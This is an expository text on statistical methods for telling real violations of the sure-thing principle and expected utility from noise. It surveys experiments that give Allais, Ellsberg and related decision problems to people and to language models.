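Only two of the 16 possible sets of answers to the four questions pass both tests. A model that answered at random would pass both one time in eight, but it would pass P2 half the time. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how many sessions it takes to distinguish such a model from a consistent one that sometimes makes mistakes.

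## Telling a violation from noise

A subject whose preferences obey the sure-thing principle will sometimes seem to violate it, because people make careless mistakes and language models pick their words partly at random. Suppose that a subject prefers f to g and f′ to g′, as P2 allows, but picks the wrong option 20% of the time in each question:

| Answers | Probability | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
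| f and f′ | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | No |
| f and g′ | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | Yes |
| g and f′ | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | Yes |
| g and g′ | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | No |

This subject reverses its choice in 32% of pairs, 16% in each direction. A subject that answered at random would reverse in 50%. Independent errors can't raise the rate above 50% as long as the subject picks the option it prefers at least half the time.

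Asking the same pair of questions twice helps the tester tell a violation from noise. The consistent subject chooses f and g′ both times in only 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of cases. A subject that really does prefer f in one question and g′ in the other, and errs equally often, chooses them both times in 0.64 × 0.64 = 41%. The tester can also repeat a single question. A consistent subject with a 20% error rate changes its answer to an identical question 32% of the time and should disagree with itself just as often between two matched questions, so only a higher rate between matched questions would suggest a violation.

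Most experiments on people ask each question once. Researchers then usually compare the two kinds of reversal, since random errors should produce both equally often. For example, 24 people out of 100 might choose f and g′, while 8 choose g and f′. If each of the 32 reversals were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The researchers would conclude that some people's preferences really change between the questions.

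### When one question is harder

This test assumes that people err equally often on both questions. Suppose the consistent subject errs 10% of the time when choosing between f and g, but 40% of the time between f′ and g′. It then chooses f and g′ in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and g and f′ in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The difference in error rates alone produces this imbalance, which could be mistaken for strong evidence against P2.

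People who prefer g and g′ produce the opposite imbalance, so in an evenly divided group the two cancel out. If 70% prefer f and f′, a gap of 12 percentage points remains (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30). Experimenters often choose the prizes so that most people will take the safer option, which makes such a gap likely.

In the common-ratio problem, where one question is a scaled-down copy of the other, we should expect different error rates in the two questions. A popular model adds random noise to the expected utility of each option, so people err more often when the options are close in value. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. In the logistic version of this model, the log odds of choosing the better option shrink by the same factor. Someone who errs 10% of the time in the original question has log odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. In the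 scaled-down question these fall to 0.55, an error rate of 37%, so the example of 10% and 40% is quite realistic.

The common-consequence problem is safer. The options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both of its questions, so this model predicts equal error rates. The rates might still differ for another reason, such as a certain prize being easier to evaluate than a gamble.

Noise can also make contingent questions look more effective than they are. In the repair-budget test, supposing that the ticket is between 1 and 11 multiplies the difference in expected utility by 1/0.11, or about nine. A model that errs 40% of the time in questions 1 and 2 would err about 2% of the time in the contingent versions. Its reversals would fall from 48% of pairs to about 5% with no change in how it reasons. It could easily pass for an Ana. For the Ellsberg urn, the factor is only 1.5. A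 subject with a 30% error rate would go from 42% reversals to 34%, a much smaller drop than the halving that Esponda and Vespa observed.

### Asking for a price

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued that the many experiments on the common-ratio problem reveal little about people's preferences unless we make strong assumptions about noise. They distinguished the common-ratio effect, a pattern in people's choices, from a common-ratio preference, which may or may not cause that pattern.

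If we assume only that people pick the option they prefer at least half the time, noise can change the share choosing the safer option by up to 50 percentage points between the two questions, even if nobody's preference changes. Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio result, a drop from 80% to 35%, is within this limit. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer option in both questions. In the first question, they all choose it, and a third of the other people choose it by mistake, which makes 80%. In the second, half of those who prefer the safer option mistakenly choose the other one, and nobody else errs, so 35% choose the safer option. This example is contrived, but we can't rule it out from the percentages alone.

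McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for values instead of choices. In one task, people might state the certain sum they would value as much as an 80% chance of $30. In the paired task, they would state the sum for which a 40% chance of winning it is as good as a 32% chance of $30. Anyone who maximises expected utility should name the same sum both times, because the second task only multiplies both chances by 0.4. Errors will push some answers up and others down, but under common assumptions they shouldn't make answers systematically higher in one task than in the other.

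In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the common-ratio effect in people without the preference. This doesn't mean that everyone maximised expected utility, because individuals varied a lot, and those whose valuations showed a common-ratio preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later studied both Allais problems over a wide range of prizes and probabilities, and found regular patterns that no leading alternative to expected utility could explain.

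### The case for counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid replied that the conclusion depends on how we model noise. If we add independent noise to the expected utility of every lottery, the resulting preferences at any moment almost never obey the independence axiom. The noise can even lead someone to choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. They consider it more natural to assume that a person's utility for money fluctuates, while at each moment the person maximises expected utility. Then scaling down the chances never changes which option is better at a given moment, so the share choosing the safer option should be the same in both questions, and the traditional comparison is fair.

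They also showed that valuations can mislead. Take someone whose utility for x dollars is √x. An 80% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it is worth 8² = $64. If noise adds 1 to the expected utility or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability, the person names $81 or $49, which average $65. Now suppose the tester divides the chances by four and asks what prize, at a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $100. The same noise now shifts the utility of the prize by 4, so the person names $144 or $16, which average $80. Scaling down the chances seems to have made the gamble more attractive, as it would for someone with a common-ratio preference, but this person's underlying preferences obey expected utility.

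McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness of averages. An alternative is to count how often each valuation is higher. Counting works in this example if the errors are independent, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that some patterns of dependent errors can produce any result.

They recommend a stricter test of choices, in which the subject violates expected utility only if the majority choice changes. The consistent subject with error rates of 10% and 40% passes, because it chooses f 90% of the time and f′ 60% of the time. The test works under many models of noise, provided that errors don't systematically favour one option. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied it to the 143 common-ratio designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues had collected:

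| Result | Share of past designs |
|---|---|
| Safer option less popular after scaling down | 79% |
| Majority switches from the safer to the riskier option | 41% |
| Majority switches from the riskier to the safer option | 7% |

The effect therefore still appears in many of the experiments under a stricter test, and it remains much more common than its opposite. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, however, each kind of majority switch appeared in 10% of cases.

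Echenique and Tserenjigmid also examined how often a test misses real violations when it allows for almost any kind of noise. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which the chooser followed prospect theory, with some noise, and clearly violated expected utility. The majority test detected the violation in 9,727 of them, while the rule that accepts any gap of up to 50 points detected it in three.

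The majority test can still go wrong when a group contains people with different preferences. Suppose that 60% of a group mildly prefer the safer option and err 15% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer the riskier one and err 1% of the time. The safer option gets 51% of the choices. If dividing the chances by four raises the error rates as in the logistic model, they become 39% and 24%. The safer option then gets only 46% of the choices, so the majority switches even though nobody's preference has changed.

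Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying individuals, and still found both Allais effects after separating preferences from noise. Their result and the majority test make it hard to dismiss the effects as noise, but McGranaghan and colleagues' criticism of the usual comparison still applies.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of test. Even a simulated chooser that follows prospect theory reverses its preference only when the options are fairly close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on one such chooser, and only 10.5% produced the common-ratio effect.

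Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, included questions in which most people would prefer the gamble. They compared a certain $20 with 45 lotteries over prizes of $10, $20 and $30, then mixed both options with another lottery. People who had chosen the certain $20 violated independence 15% of the time, while people who had chosen the gamble did so almost 40% of the time. Noise can produce such a difference, since someone who chose an option by mistake is likely to switch later. In the example with error rates of 10% and 40%, the subject switches after 40% of its f choices but 60% of its g choices. But Jain and Nielsen's result held after they controlled for how strongly people preferred each option.

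A language model suits the majority test because the tester can put each question to the same subject hundreds of times. The repair-budget test collects 200 answers per question. If the answers are independent, a share more than about 7 percentage points away from 50% is good evidence of a majority. But the 200 answers come from only 20 prompts, each sampled ten times. If the samples of each prompt always agree, the tester effectively has 20 answers, and the share has to be about 22 points away from 50% to be equally good evidence. To show a violation, the model must choose Alder by a clear majority in one question and Birch by a clear majority in the other. Shares near 50% in both questions suggest that the model is indifferent or guessing.

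### A score for sensitivity to expected utility

Matched pairs are artificial, and a tester may want to evaluate the decisions that a system makes in its ordinary work. Often there is no answer key for these decisions, since experts disagree and a good decision can turn out badly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposed scoring such decisions by how closely they track subjective expected utility, which is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. His model gives the probability of choosing option r as:

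P(r) = exp(α × EU(r)) / Σ exp(α × EU(j)), summed over all available options j

The parameter α is the sensitivity. At α = 0, the subject chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The formula has the same form as the one for sampling a token, with α in place of 1/τ and expected utilities as the scores. Helzner sets the utility of the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1. Without a fixed scale, α would have no definite value, because doubling every utility and halving α would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

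The log odds of choosing r over s are α × [EU(r) − EU(s)]. If we know the expected utilities, and they are not all equal, the choices determine α. In practice we have to estimate the expected utilities from the same choices, and the beliefs behind those choices are hard to separate from the values. A model may avoid an option because it assigns success a low probability or a low utility.

Helzner tested the method on simulated choosers with known parameters. His 90% intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities were imprecise. Replacing half of 50 choices with choices with stated probabilities narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%, although such choices should in theory reveal utilities separately from beliefs. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in α by 27%.

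He then applied the method to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between Ellsberg-style urn gambles with prizes of up to $3. Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble and then chose on the basis of the assessments. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures and estimated how much α changed as the temperature rose by 1:

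| Model and task | Estimated change in α | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o clearly became less sensitive to expected utility at higher temperatures. In the urn task, its α fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. For two gambles that differ by 0.02 in expected utility, this drop lowers its chance of choosing the better one from 90% to 74%.

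The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. The results also don't show which model is more rational, and Helzner warns against reading α that way.

A high α doesn't show that a model obeys P2 either. Helzner's method uses the model's own description of each gamble to estimate a separate set of probabilities for that gamble's prizes. It doesn't require the probability of a yellow ball to be the same in every bet on the same urn. With 30 gambles and 32 numerical features for each description, the method can fit practically any pattern of beliefs. A subject that always chooses "red" over "yellow" and "yellow or blue" over "red or blue" can get a high α, because the method can treat the subject's ambiguity aversion as pessimism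 about particular bets. To make α sensitive to these violations, a tester would have to estimate one probability for each colour and use it in every bet.

A low α is ambiguous too. The subject may be choosing carelessly, or it may be following another rule, such as maxmin, quite consistently.

### Testing the whole theory at once

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed another method that needs no answer key. The agent divides a budget among claims that each pay one dollar if a particular state occurs. The tester repeats this with different prices and checks whether any single set of probabilities and utilities could explain all the purchases.

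Andrews uses a theorem that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Let qₜ(s) be the price of a claim on state s in purchase t, and xₜ(s) the number of claims the agent buys. The tester makes a list of pairs of these quantities, subject to three rules:

- In each pair, the first quantity is larger than the second.
- Each state appears first as often as it appears second.
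- Each purchase appears first as often as it appears second.

For each pair, we divide the price that goes with the first quantity by the price that goes with the second. The Echenique-Saito condition is that the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every list that follows the rules. The purchases meet this condition if and only if they could come from someone who maximises subjective expected utility, gives every state a positive probability and is not risk-seeking.

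We can see why the condition is necessary from an agent who buys some of every claim. Such an agent keeps buying until:

qₜ(s) = p(s) × u′(xₜ(s)) / λₜ

Here u′ is the utility of one more dollar, and λₜ is the utility of a slightly larger budget in purchase t. When we multiply the price ratios, the probabilities cancel because each state appears equally often in both positions, and the λ terms cancel because each purchase does too. This leaves a product of ratios of the form u′(larger quantity)/u′(smaller quantity). For someone who isn't risk-seeking, an extra dollar is worth no more when they already have more dollars, so none of these ratios is above 1.

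A simple example has two states and two purchases:

| Purchase | Price, state 1 | Price, state 2 | Bought, state 1 | Bought, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

We pair Monday's 4 with Tuesday's 1 for state 1, and Tuesday's 4 with Monday's 1 for state 2. Each state and each day appears once in each position, so the list follows the rules. Both price ratios are 2/1, so their product is 4 and the agent fails.

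This agent has a more basic problem than a violation of P2. It spent 9 each day. On Monday, it could have bought Tuesday's claims for 6 with 3 left over, so it seems to prefer Monday's claims. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's claims for 6, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's. No consistent ranking in which more money is better can explain both purchases, whatever the agent thinks about the two states. Economists have a separate test for this, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, and a tester should run it first.

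Another agent passes that test but still fails the Echenique-Saito condition:

| Purchase | Price, state 1 | Price, state 2 | Bought, state 1 | Bought, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

On Monday, this agent could not have afforded Tuesday's claims, which would have cost 16 rather than the 8 it spent, so the purchases don't reveal contradictory preferences. But on Monday the agent bought more claims on state 1 even though they cost twice as much as claims on state 2. An expected-utility maximiser who isn't risk-seeking would do this only if state 1 seemed at least twice as likely as state 2. On Tuesday, with equal prices, the agent bought more claims on state 2, which implies that state 2 seemed at least as likely as state 1. To apply the condition, we pair 3 with 2 on Monday and 6 with 5 on Tuesday, and the product of the price ratios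 is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2.

Even this failure doesn't show that the agent violates P2. Money might be worth more to it in some states than in others. Suppose that on Monday, when the agent has 3 dollars in state 1 and 2 in state 2, another dollar is worth 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. On Tuesday, when it has 5 dollars in state 1 and 6 in state 2, another dollar is worth 0.5 in either state. The ratios of these values, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, match the prices, so both purchases are optimal. The agent adds up the values from the two states, so it satisfies P2. It also prefers more money to less in both states, so it satisfies P3. It fails because the value of an extra dollar depends on the state, whereas the theory allows only one utility function for all states.

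No two-state test of this kind can detect a violation of P2 by an agent that always wants more money. If two portfolios pay the same in one state, they can differ only in the other, and the agent will prefer whichever pays more there, whatever the shared payment is. The tester needs at least three states, as in the horse race and the Ellsberg urn.

### How far the purchases are from passing

The Echenique-Saito condition gives only a pass or a fail, so Andrews added a measure of how badly an agent fails. He multiplies the first quantity in each pair by a number e between 0 and 1 and keeps the pair only if the result is larger than the second quantity. Reducing e removes pairs, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. The score E is the largest e at which the purchases pass, and the penalty is 1 − E.

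The agent that bought 4 and 1 has a score of 1/4 and a penalty of 3/4, because the comparison of 4 with 1 counts until e falls to 1/4. For the agent that bought 3 and 2 and then 5 and 6, the comparison of 6 with 5 stops counting when e falls to 5/6, so the penalty is only 1/6. A computer can calculate E for larger sets of purchases by solving a series of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

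The penalty doesn't measure how likely the purchases were to result from error. If the agent with a penalty of 1/6 had accidentally swapped 5 and 6 on Tuesday, that slip alone would explain its failure. The tester should repeat some budgets to see how much the purchases vary, then simulate a consistent agent with as much variation. The real penalty is informative only if it is clearly larger than the simulated ones.

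If an agent passes, no other test of the same purchases can show that they conflict with the theory. But an agent that made only a few purchases may have had little chance to fail, and an agent that made only one always passes. Andrews says that nobody appeared to have applied a test like this to purchases by language models.

An agent can also fail because it is averse to ambiguity or because it likes risk. Economists have similar tests for maxmin and some other theories, so a tester can check whether the purchases fit one of those theories instead. A good fit would suggest an explanation, but the same purchases may fit several theories.

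### Which method to use

Matched pairs are the best choice for testing P2 itself. For a language model, the tester should compare the majority choices in each pair over many sessions. People may get tired of repetition, but asking each pair at least twice and counting repeated reversals helps. If only group percentages are available, the common-consequence problem is less vulnerable to unequal errors than the common-ratio problem.

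Even a clear reversal on the Allais problem does not show which assumption failed. Helzner notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the pattern by keeping the independence axiom and giving up the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Allowing "no preference" as an answer in some sessions would show whether the subject regards the gambles as comparable.

A fitted model is more useful when the decisions come from realistic work and the tester wants to compare versions of one system, for example at different temperatures. The versions should face the same decisions, and the tester should use simulated data to check that the experiment can detect a difference large enough to matter. Comparing α between unrelated tasks is unreliable because the best and worst consequences set its scale, and these may differ greatly between tasks.

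The Echenique-Saito condition suits an agent that divides a budget, such as one that manages investments or allocates supplies with a monetary value. A list of ten purchases contains many comparisons that a tester would not have thought to set up as pairs. If the agent fails by more than its ordinary variation can explain, the tester can check whether a P2 violation is the cause by writing matched pairs with the same states and similar amounts of money.

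## What tests of language models have found

Researchers have given language models many of the gambles, urn problems and dilemmas that psychologists and economists first tried on people. Most of these studies asked only one question from each matched pair, so their results show more about which options models tend to choose than about whether those choices are consistent.

### The first Allais tests

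In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reported that GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) violated independence in the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction from most people. The model became more cautious in the second choice. In Savage's version of the problem, this would mean choosing gambles II and III.

Puutio and Do later used Allais-type lotteries to test GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek. They collected 1,600 answers across four kinds of test and found that the models violated independence 36% of the time on average. They called this strikingly human-like and suggested that it emerges from training models to predict the next token. But a model with consistent preferences would violate independence just as often if it picked the wrong option in about 23.5% of its answers. Their explanation is also doubtful because later studies found very different behaviour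 in models that all began by learning to predict the next token.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared 12 models from four companies, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of their questions came from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, the subject receives $1,000, then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the subject receives $2,000, then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. This violates expected utility theory if only the final amounts matter. It doesn't violate P2, because in Savage's scheme the two versions contain the same acts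 under different descriptions.

On six questions about preferences, the larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, which had correct answers, larger models did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers slightly more rational. Long reasoning turned out to make a large difference, and these models answered without it, so their results may not mean that stronger models show the Allais pattern more often.

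### Four axioms, with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues tested fairly small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families on four axioms that together imply expected utility. Some of these models can reason before answering.

| Axiom | What the model had to choose | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One of two options, asked again in the opposite order | The same option both times |
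| Transitivity | The better option in each pair from a set of three | No cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance p of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0% to 100% | A single switch |
| Independence | One of two lotteries, then one of the same two mixed with a third | The same preference both times |

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, in every model family and at every size. Models that answered immediately often failed these basic tests, and Tak and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to estimate such a model's utility function.

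The independence score is much weaker evidence than the others, partly because the questions told the model to maximise its money, and partly because questions like the sample one involve no trade-off between safety and a bigger prize. The options in the sample question differ only in whether the 67% chance pays $30 or $20, so anyone who likes money takes the $30, including someone who always shows the Allais pattern. The weighting function that produced that pattern earlier, w(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, gives the 67% chance a weight of 0.653 in both options, so the $30 option still ranks higher. A model could therefore score perfectly on such questions and still violate independence whenever it has to choose between safety and a bigger prize.

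The continuity question is also easy. A model could pass it just by following the instruction, calculating that the gamble is worth $20 on average when p is 50%, and switching there.

Other experiments by Tak and colleagues provide better evidence, because they did not give the models a goal. In one, models chose between a certain sum and a gamble. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, it switched almost abruptly from the certain sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble paid more on average. Its answers implied almost no distortion of probabilities. A model that always chose this way would choose gambles II and IV in Savage's problem, which satisfies P2.

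When the prompt told the model to act as a frightened person, however, it almost never gambled, even at favourable odds. Every question in that experiment included a certain payment, so we don't know what the model would do with the same prompt if both options were uncertain. If it went back to comparing averages, it would choose gambles I and IV, the Allais pattern. Tak and colleagues found only a modest drop in overall compliance with the axioms under emotional instructions, but questions like their sample independence item could not have detected this violation.

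### A strong preference for known chances

Tak and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested almost always avoided unknown probabilities, far more consistently than people do. In a typical question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won $30. The one apparent exception was a version of Olmo3 that doesn't reason, which seemed neutral between the urns because it mostly chose by the order in which they appeared.

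These answers don't violate P2, because red was always the winning colour. A model that expects the unknown urn to contain fewer red balls than black should choose the known urn. The tester has to ask again with black as the winning colour to rule this out. Only a preference for the known urn both times would match the pattern Ellsberg described with two urns.

Even that would not be enough if the model is indifferent between the urns. A model that treats the two colours as equally likely gets $15 on average from either urn. It may break every tie by choosing the option with stated chances, which would look like extreme ambiguity aversion. This is plausible for models that otherwise compare average payoffs, and it would also produce the usual answers to Ellsberg's 90-ball problem. A tester could check by replacing one red ball in the known urn with a black one, which lowers that urn's average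 payoff to $14.40. A model that was only breaking ties should switch to the unknown urn, while an ambiguity-averse model should stay with the known one.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, studied risky choices in 20 models, some of which were different training stages of the same model. They asked each model 324 questions ten times, a total of 64,800 answers, and gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. All the questions came from three pairs of gambles:

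| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues presented each pair as gains and as losses, and in both orders. Some questions stated the probabilities, and others showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The prompts asked for a choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation.

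The models fell into two groups. The answers of the main commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group's answers closely resembled people's. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

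The conversational models often changed their answers when the options were reordered or framed as losses instead of gains. The reasoning models rarely did, and people were also much less sensitive to these changes than the conversational models. So calling the conversational models' inconsistencies human-like would be misleading, at least for these gambles.

Lists of past payoffs moved the conversational models even further from the higher average payoff, while the commercial reasoning models changed much less. Some change is reasonable, because a list gives less information than a stated probability. For example, a prize with a 10% chance will be missing from about 12% of lists of 20 payoffs. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the higher average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

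Comparisons of related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the gap between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and its mathematical counterpart like a reasoning model. In the Olmo3 family, the later stages of training made little systematic difference, so the gap may begin in the first stage of fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout. A lower temperature might have narrowed the gap, since GPT-4o tracked expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in Helzner's experiments.

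### Close to expected money is not the same as consistent

A chooser can depart from the higher average payoff and still satisfy independence completely. Suppose someone values x dollars at √x. When the gambles are gains, this person prefers option B in all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs:

| Pair | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 × √100 = 3.30 | 0.34 × √96 = 3.33 |
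| 2 | 0.80 × √5,000 = 56.6 | √3,500 = 59.2 |
| 3 | 0.10 × √7 = 0.26 | 0.20 × √4 = 0.40 |

Someone who compares average payoffs chooses A in the first two pairs. The cautious person chooses differently from them in two of the three pairs but never violates the independence axiom. A low correlation between a model's choices and average payoffs therefore doesn't show that the model is inconsistent. Testing whether its answers change with the order of the options can reveal inconsistency.

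With only two more questions, Ge and colleagues could have used these gambles to test independence by looking for both Allais effects in all 20 models. The first pair is half of Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, with the prizes divided by 25. The missing half is the choice that includes 96 for certain. The second pair resembles the first half of their common-ratio problem, and the missing half is a choice between a 20% chance of 5,000 and a 25% chance of 3,500.

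The researchers also fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers. In this model, a chooser gives small probabilities too much weight if the parameter γ is below 1, and too little if it is above 1. For GPT-5.1 with stated probabilities, the best estimate of γ was 0.81, but the 95% interval ran from 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the estimate. Opposite distortions can evidently explain the same few choices, so we can't tell from the fitted values whether GPT-5.1 would show the Allais pattern.

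### Adding an option or changing the question

Buchanan and Foster tested a condition with a confusingly similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, a model that chooses portfolio A twice as often as portfolio B should still do so when the tester adds a third portfolio that is clearly worse than B. In their experiments, adding a worse third portfolio could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. The change usually left the model's ranking the same and affected its choices only when the two portfolios were close in value.

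The condition concerns the list of options, whereas the independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries, so a model can violate either one without violating the other. For example, a chooser with rank-dependent utility and logistic errors satisfies the condition but can still show the Allais pattern.

All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk averse, which seems to conflict with the reasoning models' preference for higher average payoffs. But the two studies differ in more than one way. Buchanan and Foster tested models that did not reason before answering, and they described portfolios by their average return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary.

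Models can also be inconsistent in a different way when they estimate what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models written descriptions of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. For some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for one item. For others, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good to the user.

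A model's estimates of what a user would pay for two offers should be consistent with its answer about how much one price must change to make the offers equally good. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $420 for one flight and $600 for another, and the flights cost $360 and $520. The user would gain $60 from the first and $80 from the second, so the second could cost $20 more before the offers were equally good. If the model instead answers that the second flight must become $30 cheaper to match the first, its two kinds of answer imply that different flights are better.

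Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description of a user, and looked for a single set of dollar values that could explain the average answers in each group. For five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, statistical tests ruled out such a set in all nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they ruled it out in only four, probably because its answers varied so much that a steady disagreement was hard to detect. Qwen also had the largest errors on hotels, so this result doesn't show that it was the most consistent model.

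Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The inconsistency usually changed only the size of the preference, but in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured different offers.

The analysis assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices are often inconsistent too. Nothing in the experiment was uncertain, so it can't reveal a violation of the sure-thing principle, but it does give testers a reason to ask every question in the same form. If a tester asks for a price when the event is known and a choice when it is unknown, the answers may differ only because the questions took different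 forms.

### When the other player's move is known or unknown

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing the principle itself in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*. They gave Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma to GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5-max. The models chose whether to cooperate in three conditions, in which they knew that the other player had cooperated, knew that the other player had defected, or did not know which.

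The aim was to imitate people, so Deng and colleagues scored the models by how closely their cooperation rates matched those of the original students. The score is the average of six parts. Three compare the rates themselves, two compare the gaps between rates, and one checks whether the rates come in the right order. A difference in rates counts in full, and a difference in gaps counts half. A model that always defects would get the following scores:

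| What the score compares | Students | Always defects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when the move is unknown | 37% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Cooperation after the other cooperated | 16% | 0% | 0.84 |
| Cooperation after the other defected | 3% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Gap between unknown and defected | 34 points | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gap between unknown and cooperated | 21 points | 0 | 0.895 |
| Order of the three rates | Unknown highest, defected lowest | All equal | 0 |
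| Average | | | 0.694 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both scored exactly 0.694 when the prompt contained only the game. A model that copied the students' violation perfectly would have scored 1. The two models almost certainly defected every time, whatever they knew, and so obeyed the sure-thing principle.

Deng and colleagues' own method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 0.913. The method has the model summarise an imaginary participant's personality, describe that person's state of mind in the game, and then choose accordingly. A score this high is possible only if the model sometimes cooperated when the other player's move was unknown. We can't tell from the score whether the same imaginary participants would have defected in both cases where the move was known, so it doesn't prove a violation. But it does show that giving a model a role can change its answers to the questions that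 test the principle.

### Newcomb's problem and Pearl's condition

The same experiment included Newcomb's problem. In Shafir and Tversky's original version, 65% of people took only the box with the uncertain contents. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65 with all six kinds of prompt. That score could mean that the model took only the uncertain box either 100% or 30% of the time, but 100% is much more likely because the score was exactly the same for every kind of prompt.

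If so, Gemini 3 Flash took one box in Newcomb's problem but defected in the prisoner's dilemma when the prompt included no role. An evidential decision theorist could do both. With the payoffs described earlier, such a theorist would cooperate only if the chance that the other player makes the same choice is above 57%, and the model may have assigned a lower chance. Or it may have repeated a familiar answer to Newcomb's problem. Deng and colleagues did not ask what the model would do after seeing inside the box, so its choice of one box can't count as a violation of the sure-thing principle.

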